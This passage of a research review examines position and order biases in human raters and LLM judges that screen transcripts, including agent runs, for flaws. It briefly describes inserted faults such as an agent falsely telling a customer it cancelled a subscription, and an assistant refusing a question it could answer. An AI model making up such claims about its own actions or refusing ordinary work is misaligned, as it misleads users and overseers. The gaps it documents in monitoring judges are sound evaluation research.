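Average ratings were slightly higher in the original order, at 3.69 instead of 3.62 for excitement and 5.37 instead of 5.26 for positivity. Ratings made in that order were also closer to the speakers' self-reports. For speakers recorded outside exam season, the average distance from the self-report fell from 1.82 to 1.67 for excitement and from 1.20 to 1.12 for positivity. But raters agreed with each other less when they heard the utterances in order. Jaiswal and colleagues suggest that context influences people differently.

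The ordered ratings may have been closer to the self-reports because context made them more accurate, or because each rating carried over into the next (assimilation). Speakers rated their emotions only once per answer, and an answer contained about ten utterances. Assimilation would make the ratings within an answer more alike, which could bring them closer to the speaker's single report even if they missed real changes from one utterance to the next.

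Shuffling removed the story as well as the order, and a transcript would lose even more than a monologue if it were shuffled. The MuSE ratings also measure emotions in monologues, not the quality of replies, so they are weak evidence about the size of any order effect in transcript review. They do give a reason not to assume that shuffled ratings are accurate and that any difference in ordered ratings is an error.

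### How scoring one turn changes the next score

When annotators score turns one at a time, as they did for *InterMT*, the act of scoring may itself change what comes next.

*The cost of asking* tested this on 868 managers and professionals from 84 organizations, in four experiments with the same design. In one questionnaire, each person rated their business unit's strategy twice on a seven-point scale, once just after rating the general state of their organization and once after only being told to think about it. The two strategy ratings were separated by 88 other questions.

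White and colleagues grouped people by whether they had rated the organization higher or lower than the strategy. The first experiment, with 240 people, gave these averages.

| Group | Strategy rating after rating the organization | Strategy rating after only thinking about it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organization rated higher (41 people) | 4.46 | 5.15 |
| Organization rated lower (97 people) | 5.91 | 5.35 |
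| Both rated the same (102 people) | 5.53 | 5.65 |

Giving the first rating seemed to produce a contrast effect of 0.56 to 0.69 points on the second rating. The other three experiments showed the same pattern. The paper's discussion gives larger figures (1.29 to 1.86 points), but these appear to include only the people whose ratings moved in the predicted direction.

Much of the effect could come from the way the researchers formed the groups. Someone might think the organization and the strategy both deserve about a 5 but give slightly different ratings on different occasions. This person joins the "organization rated higher" group only if their strategy rating happens to be low, say 4. Their other strategy rating will probably be nearer to 5, so the extra question will look as if it lowered the rating by about a point. This is regression to the mean, and it would produce the same pattern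 in all four experiments because the researchers formed the groups the same way each time.

White and colleagues argue that the grouping doesn't favor either outcome, but that is true only if the ratings contain no random variation. They also simulated noisy ratings and found that the effect would usually still be detectable. That simulation built in an effect from the start, so it didn't test whether the grouping could create one. Across all 240 people in the first experiment, the average strategy rating was only about 0.06 points higher after the extra question.

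The earlier experiments in *Sometimes it does hurt to ask* (White, Pothos and Busemeyer, 2014) avoid the problem by using advertisements that were clearly pleasant or unpleasant, so the researchers knew in advance which kind came first. Students saw two advertisements and rated the second on a nine-point scale. In half the trials they also rated the first.

In the experiment with the clearest contrast between the two advertisements, 20 students gave the unpleasant one an average of 3.81 if they had rated the pleasant one before it and 4.36 if they had only seen the pleasant one. They gave the pleasant one 6.63 if they had rated the unpleasant one first and 5.60 if they had only seen it. In another experiment, with 50 students in the analysis, the second advertisement mixed pleasant and unpleasant images, and the ratings shifted in the same directions but by only 0.30 and 0.34 points. In a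 third experiment, some students saw a random rating that supposedly came from another participant, and their own next rating had almost no correlation with it. The effect therefore doesn't look like ordinary anchoring on a visible number.

These results are better evidence that rating one item makes the next seem more different from it. But they come from small groups of students looking at single images, so we can infer little from them about the size of the effect when each item is a page of dialogue.

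If the effect carries over, turn-by-turn scoring will create a position effect. Raters will score a bad turn more harshly after a good one, and a good turn more generously after a bad one. In a conversation with one bad turn, both shifts occur if that turn is in the middle, and they partly cancel in the average. Only the generous shift occurs if the bad turn comes first, and only the harsh one if it comes last. As an illustration, the figures from the 20 students imply that a six-turn conversation would average about 0.26 points lower on a nine-point scale with the bad turn last than with it first.

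White and colleagues also used the questionnaire data to test the belief-adjustment model. They treated the condition with two ratings as a step-by-step process and the condition with one as an end-of-sequence process. They set the model's constants from two of each person's ratings and predicted the third. The model did better than a rival based on the mathematics of quantum theory for people whose second rating was lower than their first, and slightly worse for the rest. This is only modest support. As the researchers acknowledge, different assumptions can make the belief-adjustment model predict no effect of the extra rating, and the same grouping problem affects the data it had to fit.

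### Moving the bad turn

None of these experiments measured how people's overall score for a conversation changes when the same flaw appears in a different turn. The belief-adjustment studies reordered separate clues, Asch reordered adjectives, and the role-play study did not reorder the replies. Applying their results to transcripts is therefore an inference from simpler material.

A direct test would be fairly inexpensive. A researcher could write three versions of a conversation of a dozen unrelated questions, with one wrong answer placed first, in the middle or last. Each rater would read only one version, because someone who read two would notice the change. Half the raters would score every turn before giving an overall score, and half would give only the overall score. If the step-by-step account is right, the late error should lower the overall score most among raters who score every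 turn. If the end-of-sequence account is right, the early error should lower it most among raters who give only an overall score. A large drop from the middle error in both groups would support the peak-end rule.

The study would need several different conversations, because an effect in one might depend on its particular wrong answer. A version with fifty questions instead of twelve would show whether an error's effect on the score fades as good turns accumulate, and how many raters still notice the error. A rater who skims past a mistake at turn 27 will give the conversation a high score, and so might a rater who noticed the mistake and forgave it. Asking raters afterwards to point out the worst turn would help tell them apart.

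## Whether a model judge notices a flaw wherever it occurs in a transcript

The same language model can judge every version of a conversation, with the flaw in turn 1, then in turn 2, and so on to the last turn. Its separate calls share no memory, whereas a human rater would remember the earlier versions.

If the verdict changes with the turn, the judge may have missed the flaw in some places, or it may have noticed the flaw everywhere and treated it as more serious in some places than in others. Suppose a judge notices a flaw in turn t with probability p(t), takes off w(t) points when it does, and takes off nothing when it doesn't. Then

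average penalty at turn t = p(t) × w(t).

A model judge might take off an average of 1 point for a flaw in turn 3 and 2 points for the same flaw in turn 9. This could happen if it notices the early flaw a quarter of the time and the late one half the time, and takes off 4 points whenever it notices. It could also happen if it notices both every time but takes off twice as much for the late one. A team that screens transcripts for misconduct should worry far more about the first possibility, because the judge would miss three quarters of the early flaws.

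### Moving a harmful remark through a dialogue

To measure the penalty, a researcher copies a sound transcript, puts one flaw into a chosen turn of the copy, and subtracts the copy's score from the original's. Repeating this with the flaw in other turns gives a penalty for each turn. The researcher needs the original's score because a judge that gives every flawed copy 4 out of 10 might also give the original a 4, which would make the penalty zero.

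Ivry and Watanabe (2026), in *LALM-as-a-Judge*, used this design on spoken dialogues. They took 100 harmless dialogues of 3 to 10 turns from a synthetic collection. Each turn is one speaker's utterance, so the longest dialogues have only about five exchanges. GPT-4o rewrote one turn at a time to include one of eight kinds of harmful content, such as violence, harassment or deception, at one of five levels of severity. A speech synthesizer read the new text in the original speaker's voice. Rewriting each of roughly 600 turns in 40 ways produced 24,000 dialogues, each with one harmful turn.

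Many of the flaws were subtle. The mildest grade was a barely noticeable hint of unease. One example of deception from Ivry and Watanabe's conference slides is "Just do it now. Trust me." in turn 6 of 8. Five people checked a sample of 160 dialogues without knowing which turn had changed. They marked as unsafe 90% of the mildest versions, 96% of the next grade and all of the more severe ones. They also marked 15% of the harmless originals as unsafe. The published figures combine all turns, so they don't show whether people noticed early and late flaws equally often.

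Four small judge models scored each dialogue from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). Qwen2-Audio, Audio Flamingo 3 and MERaLiON accept both speech and text, while Llama 3.1 8B accepts only text.

### How Ivry and Watanabe measured position bias

For each grade of severity, they subtracted the average score of the flawed dialogues from the average score of the harmless ones. A judge's sensitivity is the smallest of the five differences, so it describes the grade that the judge found hardest to detect. For dialogues of a given length,

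position bias = sensitivity with the flaw in the last turn − sensitivity with the flaw in the first turn.

Suppose the harmless eight-turn dialogues average 0.90, and the highest average among the five grades is 0.70 with the flaw in turn 1 and 0.45 with the flaw in turn 8. Sensitivity is then 0.20 for the first turn and 0.45 for the last, so the position bias is 0.45 − 0.20 = +0.25. A positive value means the late flaw lowered the score more. The 0.90 cancels out of the position bias because both sensitivities use the same harmless dialogues.

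Ivry and Watanabe calculated this for every length from 3 to 10 turns and averaged the absolute values. A selection of the results, sorted by position bias:

| Judge and input | Sensitivity | Average position bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-Audio, transcript only | 0.229 | 0.029 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, with the original transcript | 0.280 | 0.070 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, with a speech recognizer's transcript | 0.294 | 0.095 |
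| Qwen2-Audio, transcript and audio | 0.231 | 0.294 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, transcript only | 0.457 | 0.310 |

The two judges that only read the transcript, Qwen2-Audio and Llama, are the most relevant to ordinary transcript review. Moving the flaw between the first turn and the last changed Qwen2-Audio's sensitivity by only 0.03 on average, but changed Llama's by 0.31, about two thirds of Llama's overall sensitivity.

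The averages leave out the sign, so they show how much the turn mattered but not whether judges penalized early or late flaws more. Ivry and Watanabe suggest that long inputs combining speech and text may make a judge give more weight to recent turns, but the averages are equally consistent with more weight on early turns. Ivry and Watanabe also compared the other turns with the first and again found large position biases that depended on the type of input.

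Sensitivity comes from the hardest grade, which is usually a mild one, so the measure is weak evidence of how a judge treats obvious flaws. A judge could have a large position bias and still penalize an explicit threat equally whichever turn it appears in.

Random variation also keeps the averages above zero, because they are averages of absolute values, and a deviation in either direction adds to them. There were only about a dozen dialogues of each length. If the position bias at each length had a standard error of 0.03, an unbiased judge would still average about 0.024. Qwen2-Audio's 0.029 could therefore be mostly noise. For noise to produce Llama's 0.31, the standard error would have to be nearly 0.4, which is implausible on a scale from 0 to 1.

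Ivry and Watanabe applied the same comparison to the ordering of severity, counting how many of the ten pairs of grades a judge put in the right order. Llama's position bias on this measure averaged 0.141, so moving the flaw changed the number of correctly ordered pairs by about one or two. For Audio Flamingo 3, with both speech and text, the figure was 0.016. A judge can therefore rank the severity of flaws consistently whichever turn they occur in, even if its penalties vary.

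### Are sensitive judges less stable?

Ivry and Watanabe conclude that high sensitivity often comes with worse stability across turns. This is partly arithmetic, since a judge that deducts little for any flaw has little room to vary. But arithmetic can't explain all of it, because position bias also differs as a proportion of sensitivity. Llama's position bias is about two thirds of its sensitivity, compared with an eighth for Qwen2-Audio on transcripts.

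In the table, Qwen2-Audio's sensitivity was practically the same with and without audio, but its position bias was ten times as large with audio. This suggests that the trade-off isn't inevitable, but the two results also came from different prompts. Ivry and Watanabe tried five prompts and kept the most sensitive one for each kind of input, which was a basic prompt for transcripts alone and a prompt with four scored examples for transcripts with audio. The extra bias could come from the audio, the examples or both.

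A judge that is sensitive overall can still barely detect some kinds of harm. Sensitivity was close to zero or negative for some combinations of input and kind of harm, and judges did not reliably detect deception from transcripts alone. A developer choosing a judge for its stability should first check that it detects every kind of harm that matters.

### A moved flaw is a slightly different flaw

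GPT-4o wrote a new harmful remark for every turn, to fit what the speaker was saying there. A mild threat in an opening question and a mild threat in a farewell may therefore not be equally serious. Averaging over dialogues and eight kinds of harm removes some of these differences, but it would not remove a consistent tendency by GPT-4o to write bolder remarks for closing turns, which would make every judge seem to give more weight to later turns.

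The rest of the dialogue stayed unchanged, so after a threat in turn 1, both speakers chat about cars or cooking for nine more turns as if nobody had said anything unusual. A reader might reasonably take the threat as a joke. A threat in the last turn has no calm reply after it to suggest this, so a judge that penalizes the late threat more may simply be using the context well.

Llama's bias is probably too large to be explained completely by differences in wording or context, since Qwen2-Audio was given the same transcripts and the turn hardly affected its judgments. But Qwen2-Audio was only half as sensitive as Llama, so those differences may also have affected it less.

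A conversation made of unrelated questions avoids most of these problems, because researchers can move a wrong answer together with its question without changing a word. But the results are less informative about natural conversation.

### Asking the judge to name the turn

A score alone can't show whether a judge noticed a flaw, but the judge can also say where the flaw is. In RankJudge, Tang and colleagues tested 21 judges on pairs of conversations in which one conversation had a single flawed reply. A judge got credit only if it correctly identified the better conversation, the flawed turn and which of seven types of flaw it contained. In a conversation of three turns, a random guess would be right one time in 42.

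The flaws were meant to escape a careless reader. In one conversation about a machine-learning paper, the user asks whether certain "indicator things" are learned during training. The assistant correctly explains what they are and how they work, then adds that it can't determine from the material whether the training procedure adjusts them. The answer is plainly in the paper, so this is an unnecessary refusal, but it is easy to miss because the rest of the paragraph is good.

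The instructions specified that the worse conversation had exactly one problematic reply, so the judges had to find a flaw but didn't have to decide whether it was serious enough to mention. RankJudge therefore isolates noticing better than the spoken dialogues do, although a judge in ordinary use isn't told that there is a flaw to find.

Tang and colleagues break down the difficulty of the pairs by type of flaw, user behavior and subject. They could also break it down by turn, because every pair comes with the number of its flawed turn. The main risk would be confusing the effect of the turn with the effect of the type of flaw. Two of the seven types can't occur in the opening turn, so the mix of types differs between early and late flaws.

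Their rating method shows how much the type matters. It gives each judge a rating and each pair a difficulty on the same scale, with

probability of full credit = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − rating) / 400)).

The median difficulty was 1525 for pairs in which the assistant failed to ask for a needed clarification and 849 for pairs with an invented answer or an unnecessary refusal. The ratings imply the following chances of full credit on a typical pair.

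| Judge (rating) | Missed clarification | Invented answer or unnecessary refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (1959) | 92% | over 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (1510) | 48% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (762) | 1% | 38% |

These are predictions from the fitted ratings, not counts of correct answers, but they still show that changing the type of flaw can halve a mid-ranked judge's chance of full credit. Unless an analysis by turn compares flaws of the same type, a difference between types could easily look like primacy or recency.

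Two other features of the dataset would complicate the analysis. According to the paper's outline of the procedure, the flawed turn is drawn in advance, but the published prompt tells the model writing the conversation to pick the turn itself. That model may have put flaws where they were easiest to hide. Tang and colleagues also removed the hardest 5% of pairs, since these were the most likely to have wrong labels. If flaws in middle turns are especially hard to find, this filtering removed some of the best evidence for a position effect.

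The model that writes the flaws can also affect how judges rank. GPT-5.5 wrote the main set of flaws and ranked second among the judges. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a smaller set, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Claude Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, while the other 19 judges kept almost the same order. A judge apparently has an advantage with flaws it wrote, so a team testing its own judge should use another model to insert them.

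When the judges scored one conversation at a time, the guide reserved 10 out of 10 for a clean conversation and allowed at most 6 for one with a clear flaw, whichever turn the flaw was in. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the good conversation of a pair over 4 points higher than the flawed one on average. For the three weakest judges, the gap was less than 1 point. If a judge took off 5 points for each flaw it noticed and never raised a false alarm, a gap of 1 point would mean that it noticed one flaw in five. The judges also marked whether each conversation was flawed and named its worst turn, and these answers could be used to estimate p(t) and w(t) directly.

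### Why a judge must also see clean runs

Mohammadi (2026) applied the method to agent runs in *trajectory-judge*. In a simulated support desk, a program follows a six-step script. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, checks whether the customer is eligible for a refund, pays the refund or passes the case to a person, and replies. Mohammadi made 300 faulty runs, each by changing one thing in a correct run, and mixed them with 100 correct ones.

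The usual measure of success is recall, the share of faulty runs that a judge flags, but recall can be well above zero even when the judge has detected nothing. One of Mohammadi's judges, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, received only the customer's request and the final reply. Four of the six kinds of fault leave the reply unchanged, so the judge received the same text for those faulty runs as for the correct run. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the kind of fault, because it also flagged many correct runs.

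Mohammadi's remedy is to compare each faulty run with the correct run it came from:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged.

This judge's paired discrimination is zero for faults that leave the reply unchanged. Three of the judges compare as follows over all six kinds of fault.

| Judge | Recall | Correct runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
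| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 14B, request and reply only | 61% | 33% | +0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, told to check every step | 86% | 0% | +0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to check every step | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |

Llama 3.1 8B is the best of the three by recall alone, flagging 397 of the 400 runs. It would appear stable in a test of position, because it would flag a run wherever the fault was. The same model had the largest position bias in the spoken dialogues, where its scores could move up and down, but such a bias can't show up in yes-or-no verdicts that are nearly always "yes".

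If every original has a separate version for each turn the flaw can appear in, as in the spoken dialogues, the false-alarm rate cancels out when turns are compared. It doesn't cancel if early and late flaws come from different transcripts. The judge that read only requests and replies flagged 23 of 34 correct runs that ended in a refund, but none of the 50 in which the program passed the case on because the deadline had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. Faults that could occur only in refund runs therefore had the highest recall. If those had also been the late faults, the judge would have appeared to show a strong recency effect, even though it couldn't see any of the faults.

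Mohammadi's runs can't show whether position matters to judges that see every step, because each kind of fault occurs at a particular stage of the script. A difference that looks like an effect of position could therefore come from the kind of fault. In a further experiment, Qwen2.5 14B saw every step but was told to judge the reply. It caught all 100 refunds that the program had paid without an eligibility check or for the wrong amount. At the earlier policy step, it caught 32 of 50 lookups for an invented product but only 6 of 50 cases where the program had fetched the order again instead of the policy.

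The judge caught the later faults but missed many of the earlier ones, a pattern that resembles recency. When told to check each step, the same model caught all of these faults, early and late, so the early steps were legible to it. When focused on the reply, it either overlooked a pointless lookup or did not count it as worth reporting, which is a defensible reading of the instructions.

### Flaws that a judge reads and accepts

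The sixth kind of fault in *trajectory-judge* is an invented promise at the end of the final reply. In one run, the agent tells the customer that it has also canceled a subscription, although no subscription appears in the record. Qwen2.5 14B, told to check every step, caught this kind of fault in 9 of 50 runs. If judges paid most attention to the end of a transcript, it should have been the easiest kind to catch.

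The judge's written explanations show that failing to notice the flaw was only part of the problem. In 39 of the 41 runs that it wrongly passed, the judge discussed the reply, and in 11 of those it mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it. For those 11 at least, p was 1 and w was 0. The judge was already reading the last turn but did not compare the promise with the earlier steps, so a prompt that drew its attention to that turn would not have helped.

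The result depends heavily on the sentences that Mohammadi wrote, and different promises could give a much higher or lower detection rate. The judge caught one of the four sentences, an apology that promised a voucher, all 8 times, but caught the other three only once in 42 attempts.

A judge can also be better at locating a flaw than at deciding whether a run has one. Llama 3.1 8B flagged almost every run, including all the correct ones, but when it flagged a faulty run, it named the right step 75% of the time. Its locations evidently contained information about the faults that its yes-or-no verdicts didn't, so a judge's location for a flaw is worth recording even when its verdict is useless.

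Even when a judge notices a flaw, how heavily it penalizes the flaw may depend on the turn in which it occurs. *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* compares how models and people respond to the order of evidence. The human pattern can depend on when people update their opinion, and many models diverged from it. The models' biases were stronger in newer models than in their predecessors. Theories about human readers are therefore an unreliable basis for predicting a model judge's bias. Newer models also may not weigh early and late turns more evenly, even though the best of them have become less sensitive to which of two candidates comes first.

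A team can find out which problem a judge has by having it score each flawed transcript in two separate calls. In the first call, the judge also lists any flaws with their turn numbers. In the second, the team points out the flaw and asks only for a score. If an early flaw lowers the score less than a late one in the first call but by the same amount in the second, the judge was probably missing some of the early flaws. If the difference remains, the judge is weighing early and late flaws differently, and the team has to decide whether that is justified. Asking for a list of flaws may itself make the judge read more carefully, as the change of instructions did in Mohammadi's experiment, so the team should also collect some scores without asking for the list.

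### From ten turns to two hundred steps

None of these transcripts is long. The spoken dialogues end after ten utterances and the support-desk runs after six steps, while some agent runs have 200 steps. The judges for the spoken dialogues and support-desk runs were also small models from around 2024. RankJudge tested some of the strongest models of early 2026, but not on long agent runs.

The best-known evidence about longer inputs is *Lost in the Middle* (2023), in which Nelson Liu and colleagues gave language models a question and a long series of passages, one of which contained the answer. Models did best when that passage was near the beginning or the end, and worse when it was in the middle. The models are now obsolete, and the task was easier than judging in one respect, because a model that knows the question can look for matching words. A judge looking for anything wrong in an agent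 run doesn't know which words to look for, and a fault such as a skipped check leaves no words to match. So even if a model can find a known fact in a long text, that doesn't show it will notice an unexpected flaw there.

In a long transcript, the distance between two related turns may matter more than the position of either. A judge must connect a later claim with an earlier one to recognize a contradiction, and must check a promise against everything the agent did to recognize that it was invented. In RankJudge, the two turns belong to one short conversation, but an agent could receive an instruction in step 5 and violate it in step 180. Moving the violation to step 20 would change both its position and its distance from the instruction, so an experimenter would have to vary the two separately to learn which one affects the judge.

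Real faults may also be harder to notice than the ones researchers insert. Mohammadi ran Qwen2.5 14B as the support desk agent for 60 episodes, and a rule-based check found 13 in which it was at fault, each time for stopping too early. The same model, used as a judge and told to check every step, flagged 6 of the 13, compared with 44 of 50 artificial early stops. In the seven episodes it passed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that sounded like a solution. The artificial early stops ended in a holding message, so it was much more obvious that the agent hadn't finished.

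## Which remedies have been tested, and what they achieved

Remedies for order effects and anchoring work in four ways. Some remove the cause, for example by starting a new conversation for every transcript. Others cancel the bias on average, correct it afterwards, or prepare the judge to resist it. Researchers have tested most of these remedies on short answers. A remedy that works for candidate order may do nothing for turn order.

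### Removing the cause

If a model judges each transcript in a fresh context, the other transcripts cannot affect its verdict because the model does not see them. Temkit recommends fresh contexts for high-stakes decisions, but *AMEL* could not test how well they work because it used verdicts from fresh conversations as the baseline for measuring every shift. Xie and Alanwar's tests showed that judging an item alone is not always more accurate than taking the majority verdict from many batches.

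Temkit tested long conversations that contained no verdicts. GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B reviewed 21 pieces of code after 50 factual questions, such as the capital of France, and their answers. The average shift was 0.05 for GPT-4.1 Nano and 0.18 for Llama, compared with 0.30 and 0.45 after 50 balanced verdicts. Earlier verdicts therefore matter much more than earlier text in general, but unrelated text can still shift a small model's judgments. The test doesn't show what would happen if a developer deleted the verdicts but kept the judged items.

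Judging each item in a fresh context means repeating the scoring guide, which increases the input proportionally more for short items than for long ones. With a scoring guide of 2,000 tokens and comments of 100 tokens, putting 25 comments in one prompt cuts the input from 52,500 tokens to 4,500. With ten transcripts of 50,000 tokens each, batching cuts it only from 520,000 to 502,000. Judging those transcripts one at a time in a running conversation would take about 2.8 million input tokens, because every request repeats the earlier transcripts, although providers usually charge less for cached text.

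Scoring each transcript in its own call also removes candidate order. Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, compared separate scoring with pairwise judging on recorded conversations between strangers, who talked for at least 25 minutes and then rated how the conversation went. Each pair combined one of the 91 most successful conversations with one of the 35 least successful, and the judges read only the transcripts. The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge favored the more successful conversation.

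| Judge | Scoring each conversation separately | Comparing the two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 73.4% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 94.3% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 71.4% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.3% | 91.0% |

Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 chose whichever conversation came first about 90% of the time, so separate scoring helped them a great deal. It made little difference to Qwen3.5 and lowered Qwen3-Omni's accuracy. Always choosing the longer conversation would have been right 83.2% of the time, so even the good results are less impressive than they seem. Züfle and colleagues also tested the judges on calls in which people booked or changed flights with a voice agent. No judge identified the more capable agent more often than a rule that picked the shorter call (65.0%), so a judge free of candidate order effects can still be inaccurate.

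Reviewers cannot anchor on an earlier score they haven't seen. The anchoring experiments compared judges who saw the score with judges who did not, so they measured the harm of showing it and did not test hiding it as a separate remedy. Hiding an accurate score also withholds useful evidence. A team can avoid most of that loss by revealing the earlier score only after the reviewer has recorded one, and then combining the two.

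### Random and planned orders

People can't choose to forget the previous transcript, so teams usually randomize the order, which turns a systematic advantage into noise. If each later place in a batch of ten adds 0.1 points, the last transcript in a fixed order gains 0.9 points over the first. Random ordering favors no transcript in advance, but each score still contains a position error with a standard deviation of about 0.29 points. Averaging four raters who each have a separate random order reduces that standard deviation to 0.14.

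Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, point out that randomizing the order is not enough for a one-off contest, because the contestants still perform in a single order. The same problem arises when one person reads a transcript once before a company decides whether to release a model.

Planned orders can cancel more of the order effects than random ones. If a second rater goes through the ten transcripts backwards, each transcript's two places add up to 11, and a steady drift in the scores cancels exactly. Reversing the order doesn't balance the effect of the preceding transcript, though. For four transcripts, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB balance both drift and the effect of the preceding transcript, because each transcript appears once in every place and once immediately after each of the others. This requires four raters to each read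 all four transcripts.

If a model has to judge items in batches, Temkit recommends alternating likely "yes" items with likely "no" items. The evidence for this is weak, because verdicts in the alternating order differed more from those in fresh conversations than verdicts in the sorted order did. Alternating also requires a developer to know the likely verdicts in advance.

Balancing orders exactly, rather than shuffling them at random, may not be worth much extra effort. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studied the order in which a scoring guide lists the possible scores, which can also influence a judge. With ten calls per item, scores from random orders agreed with human ratings almost exactly as well as scores from balanced orders. Repeating one fixed order was clearly worse only for strongly biased judges, and about three random orders gave most of the benefit. A team that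 scores long transcripts one at a time could therefore call the judge three times per transcript, reshuffling the score options each time, at three times the cost.

### Judging every pair in both orders

A pair of candidates has two orders, so a model can judge both. Suppose the better answer has a true advantage of 0.4 and whichever answer comes first gets a bonus of 0.8, both measured in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing).

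| Case | Log-odds for the better answer | Chance that it wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It comes first | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 | 77% |
| It comes second | 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 | 40% |
| Average of the two probabilities | – | 58.5% |
| Average of the two log-odds | 0.4 | 59.9% |
| No position bias | 0.4 | 59.9% |

Averaging the probabilities gives the right winner but understates the margin, and the error grows with the bonus. With a bonus of 3 instead of 0.8, the average would be 51.8%. Averaging the log-odds removes the bonus exactly if it is the same size in both orders. The error in the margin matters when a developer uses the probability itself, for example as a reward in training.

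Many judges return only a verdict, and the usual rule is to keep it if both orders agree and otherwise declare a tie. In the example, if the two calls vary independently, the better answer wins 31% of pairs, the worse one wins 14%, and 55% are ties. An unbiased judge that answered twice would still tie on 48% of pairs. For both judges, 69% of the decided pairs go to the better answer. Under these assumptions, position bias reduces the number of decided pairs but not their accuracy.

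If a judge always picks the first answer, showing it each pair in both orders produces two conflicting verdicts. Every pair then counts as a tie, and every candidate ends up with the same win rate. This removes the bias but leaves no information about which candidate is better. Phi-4 came close to this with the recorded conversations. When Züfle and colleagues gave it every pair in both orders, its accuracy was exactly at chance.

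Lukassen and colleagues averaged the probabilities from the two orders for their typed decision models, which doubled the number of calls. Accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +3.8 points, and only the largest gain was clearly more than chance. Averaging makes the judgment fair between positions but does not necessarily improve accuracy much.

Soumik (2026), in another paper called *Judging the Judges*, tested the tie rule on two sets of short answers, MT-Bench and LLMBar. For MT-Bench, the table shows agreement with human preferences, some of which were ties. Each LLMBar pair has one clearly better answer and one that is only superficially attractive.

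| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, both orders | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, both orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |

Soumik concludes that swapping is harmful on data like LLMBar, but much of the loss comes from the scoring. When the verdict flips with the order, swapping records a tie, which always counts as wrong, whereas a single call would be right about half the time by chance. GPT-4o's 11-point drop is what you would expect if it flipped on about 22% of pairs. Giving half a point for each tie would restore most of the loss. On MT-Bench, recording flips as ties earns some credit, because a tie is correct when people also called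 the pair a tie.

A team should therefore use the tie rule if it can act on ties, for instance by sending those pairs to a person. If it needs a winner for every pair, it can average probabilities instead, or use more calls.

Swapping the order of two transcripts doesn't correct for the effects of turn order within each one. If judges give too little weight to an early flaw, they do so whether that transcript comes first or second. With a turn-position effect of u, the two log-odds in the example become 0.4 + u + 0.8 and 0.4 + u − 0.8, which average to 0.4 + u.

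### Estimating the bias and subtracting it

A team can also estimate the bonus for first place and subtract it. *DIAL* (2026) does this with a Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which gives every candidate a strength on the log-odds scale. With the order included, the model is

log-odds that i beats j when i comes first = strength of i − strength of j + bonus.

This can work without judging every pair twice. Suppose A comes first against B, B first against C, and C first against A. Adding the three log-odds cancels the strengths and leaves three times the bonus. But if a company always lists its new agent second, no calculation can separate the agent's quality from the effect of its position. *DIAL* then uses a limited number of human comparisons to bring the corrected verdicts closer to human preferences.

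Each judge needs its own estimate of position bias. In *BayesJudge*, the estimated bias was −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where negative values mean a preference for second place. The Claude Haiku 4.5 estimate is a reason not to assume that every 2026 judge can do without a correction, although Lukassen and colleagues found no position bias in the ones they tested. One estimate per judge may not be enough, because the same judge can favor different positions on different tasks. Judging both orders avoids this problem.

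Other corrections change the scale of the scores. Züfle and colleagues shifted and stretched each judge's scores so that their average and spread matched those of human ratings on 32 reference conversations. This brought different judges' score distributions much closer together, even on the flight calls, where the average distance between them fell from 1.44 to 0.29. But shifting and stretching can't change which of two conversations has the higher score, so it can't correct a ranking that an order effect has reversed.

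*MELISSA* (2025) splits a conversation into segments, has a model score them, and learns from human scores how to correct the model's scores. On 100 technical interviews that an AI system had conducted and experts had scored, the correction alone reduced the error by more than half. GPT-4o-mini with corrected scores did better than Claude 3.5 without correction. An optional step in which a model audited the scores had mixed results and often made good scores worse.

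*MELISSA* attributes the gain to correcting the models' use of the rating scale, arguing that they could tell good interviews from bad ones but used the wrong numbers. Such a correction can greatly reduce error without reducing an order effect. For example, a judge might score every interview 2 points too high, plus another 0.5 if the worst answer comes early. With equal numbers of early and late cases, subtracting 2.25 from every score reduces the average error from 2.25 to 0.25, but the gap between early and late cases is still 0.5. The correction alone halved the error in *MELISSA*, so the result also doesn't show that splitting the interviews helped.

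### Correcting a rater's session

Wang and Pananjady's method is for a person who scores items one after another and can't go back. They recruited 240 workers to judge five circles of different sizes. Each worker saw one circle at a time and estimated which tenth of the set it belonged to by size, with a bonus for accuracy. Each of the 120 possible orders went to two workers. When circles appeared later, the two smallest got lower scores and the largest got slightly higher ones, as the calibration theory predicts.

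Their model assumes that a rater compares each item only with the ones before it. The score of item t is then

score = r / (t + 1) + random error,

where r is the item's rank among the first t items, counting from the worst. The first item always gets about 1/2, however good it is, because there is nothing to compare it with. The second gets 1/3 or 2/3. Wang and Pananjady prove that, for a random order, r / (t + 1) is the best estimate of the item's place in the whole set that a rater could give at that moment. A rater can therefore do everything right and still produce scores that rank the items wrongly.

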